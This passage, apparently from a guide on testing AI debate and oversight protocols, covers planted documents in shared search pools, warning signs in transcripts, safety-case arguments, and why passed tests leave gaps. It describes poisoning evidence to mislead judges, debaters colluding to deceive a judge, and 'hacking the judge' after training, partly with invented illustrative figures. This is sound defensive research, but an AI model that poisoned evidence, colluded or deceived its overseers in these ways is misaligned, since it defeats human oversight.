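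But the honest debater had a clean search throughout. When both debaters' searches return the planted documents, accuracy falls by 24 points (95% interval 18 to 30). When only the honest side's search returns them, accuracy is 67%, close to the 65% for missing documents. This suggests much of the harm comes from planted documents pushing genuine ones out of the honest side's results. The 79% figure would apply in practice only if the operator could keep the honest side's search clean, but the operator doesn't know which side is honest.

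Debate and consultancy both have an attack success rate of 34% when everyone can see the planted documents, yet debate is right 58% of the time and consultancy 47%. Debate's 58% is the highest of the three in that column, but it is not much better than tossing a coin. Debate's five-point lead over the verifier on clean evidence could be due to chance. Consultancy's negative score means that an adviser does slightly better by lying.

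Acting only on confident verdicts also gives little protection against planted documents. In the clean debates, 110 of the 120 verdicts with at least 90% confidence were right. When planted documents were visible to all, only 56 of 90 such verdicts were right, so this rule would have let 34 errors through.

### Warning signs in transcripts

The scores don't show why a judge went wrong, so the tester should also read a sample of transcripts, including some that ended in the right verdict. In their programming experiments, Elasky and colleagues reviewed about 20 transcripts for each combination of right or wrong solution and right or wrong verdict, using a fixed list of questions, such as whether the judge worked through the problem itself. Rates based on 51 to 89 transcripts were uncertain by 10 to 13 points either way, precise enough to reveal a common fault but not a small difference.

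| Sign | What it may mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cite documents with one origin | Their agreement is not independent confirmation | Compare authors, dates and wording, and look for a common source |
| The honest side concedes, or stops citing, for lack of sources | Its search missed the genuine documents, or someone hid them | Search the clean pool for documents that it could have used |
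| The verdict rests on a single document | One planted page could decide the question | Remove that document from the transcript and ask a fresh judge |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, the answer to a question about a medicine may really depend on one large trial. The tester should count how often each sign appears with clean evidence and check whether it appears more often under attack.

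When participants have different roles, it is easy to miss that they share the same model and evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that read the same evidence. If they agree, that suggests the evidence can be read only one way, but not that it is true.

When several models discuss a question or judge it together, the tester should record each model's answer beforehand. In tests where models judged whether code was correct, *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that most of the agreement after a debate would have formed even if the models had answered a second time without seeing each other's views. Once the models agree, an auditor can no longer use their disagreements to find doubtful cases.

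### Putting the results into a safety argument

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show why a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains the agent through debate, continues training it during use, and runs it in a data centre with no outside connection. The developer then has to defend four claims:

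1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Test results mainly bear on the second claim, which requires the human judgments that settle debates to have only limited systematic error. Random errors should average out over training. Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting this claim with trial debates on questions that have known answers. They also list possibilities that would undermine the evidence, which they call "defeaters". Nobody knows how low the error has to be, the results may not carry over to questions without known answers, and judges may have unnoticed biases.

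The argument's examples of systematic error are claims that exploit human biases or emotions, but a planted document that misleads every judge also causes systematic error. The isolated data centre keeps the agent off the live web, but it doesn't remove false documents that someone has already copied in. A developer using this argument should therefore add a separate claim about the integrity of the evidence pool, with its own evidence.

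The claim in the safety case should specify the judge, the pool and the adversary. For example, the invented results might support the claim that with up to five planted documents visible to all, the judge is right on at least 52% of questions like those tested (the lower end of the interval around 58%). A bound that low would be a reason to reject the protocol for a shared pool, unless other controls keep planted documents out, in which case the argument depends on the evidence for those controls.

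Planted documents also complicate the fourth claim, which uses the error rate to calculate how likely the agent is to make enough errors to cause harm. Suppose five wrong answers out of 100 are enough to cause harm, and the error rate is 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. But if the questions come in 20 groups of five, and each group relies on a single document so that its answers are all right or all wrong, the chance is about 18% at the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues warn that their calculation fails if separate runs of the agent can coordinate, but a planted document could make errors occur together even if the runs don't coordinate.

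One proposal for important outputs is to repeat the debate several times and use the result only if it passes every time. This catches occasional lapses by the judge, but it is much less useful if every repetition draws on the same contaminated pool of evidence.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more broadly, because developers tend to prepare them after building a system, whereas other safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. For a protocol that retrieves documents, managing hazards this way means repeating the test whenever the judge, the search service or the sources change.

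### What a passed test leaves open

The adversary can adapt after the test. If a weakness affects one question in 200, there is a 23% chance that none of the 290 test questions will reveal it, and an adversary who finds it can target the questions it affects. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores as well as its average. The tester could also let a separate team revise its planted documents after seeing each round of results, and report how the attack success rate changes with the number of rounds, though the result would cover only the attacks that team thought of.

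The debaters may adapt too. In these tests, models argue for wrong answers because the tester tells them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might argue for them differently. After training models through debate, Kenton and colleagues concluded that, with current methods, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" unless developers restrict the debaters. A test on untrained debaters is therefore weak evidence of how the same models will behave after they have been rewarded for winning.

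Passing a test with one system does not show that a protocol will work with a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones, using Elo ratings, a scale of ability borrowed from chess. For debate, the estimated success rate was 51.7% when the overseen system was 400 points ahead, and it fell further for stronger systems. The estimate assumes that the debaters oppose each other. If both would rather deceive the judge, neither has a reason to expose a planted document, even if its own search has shown the document to be false.
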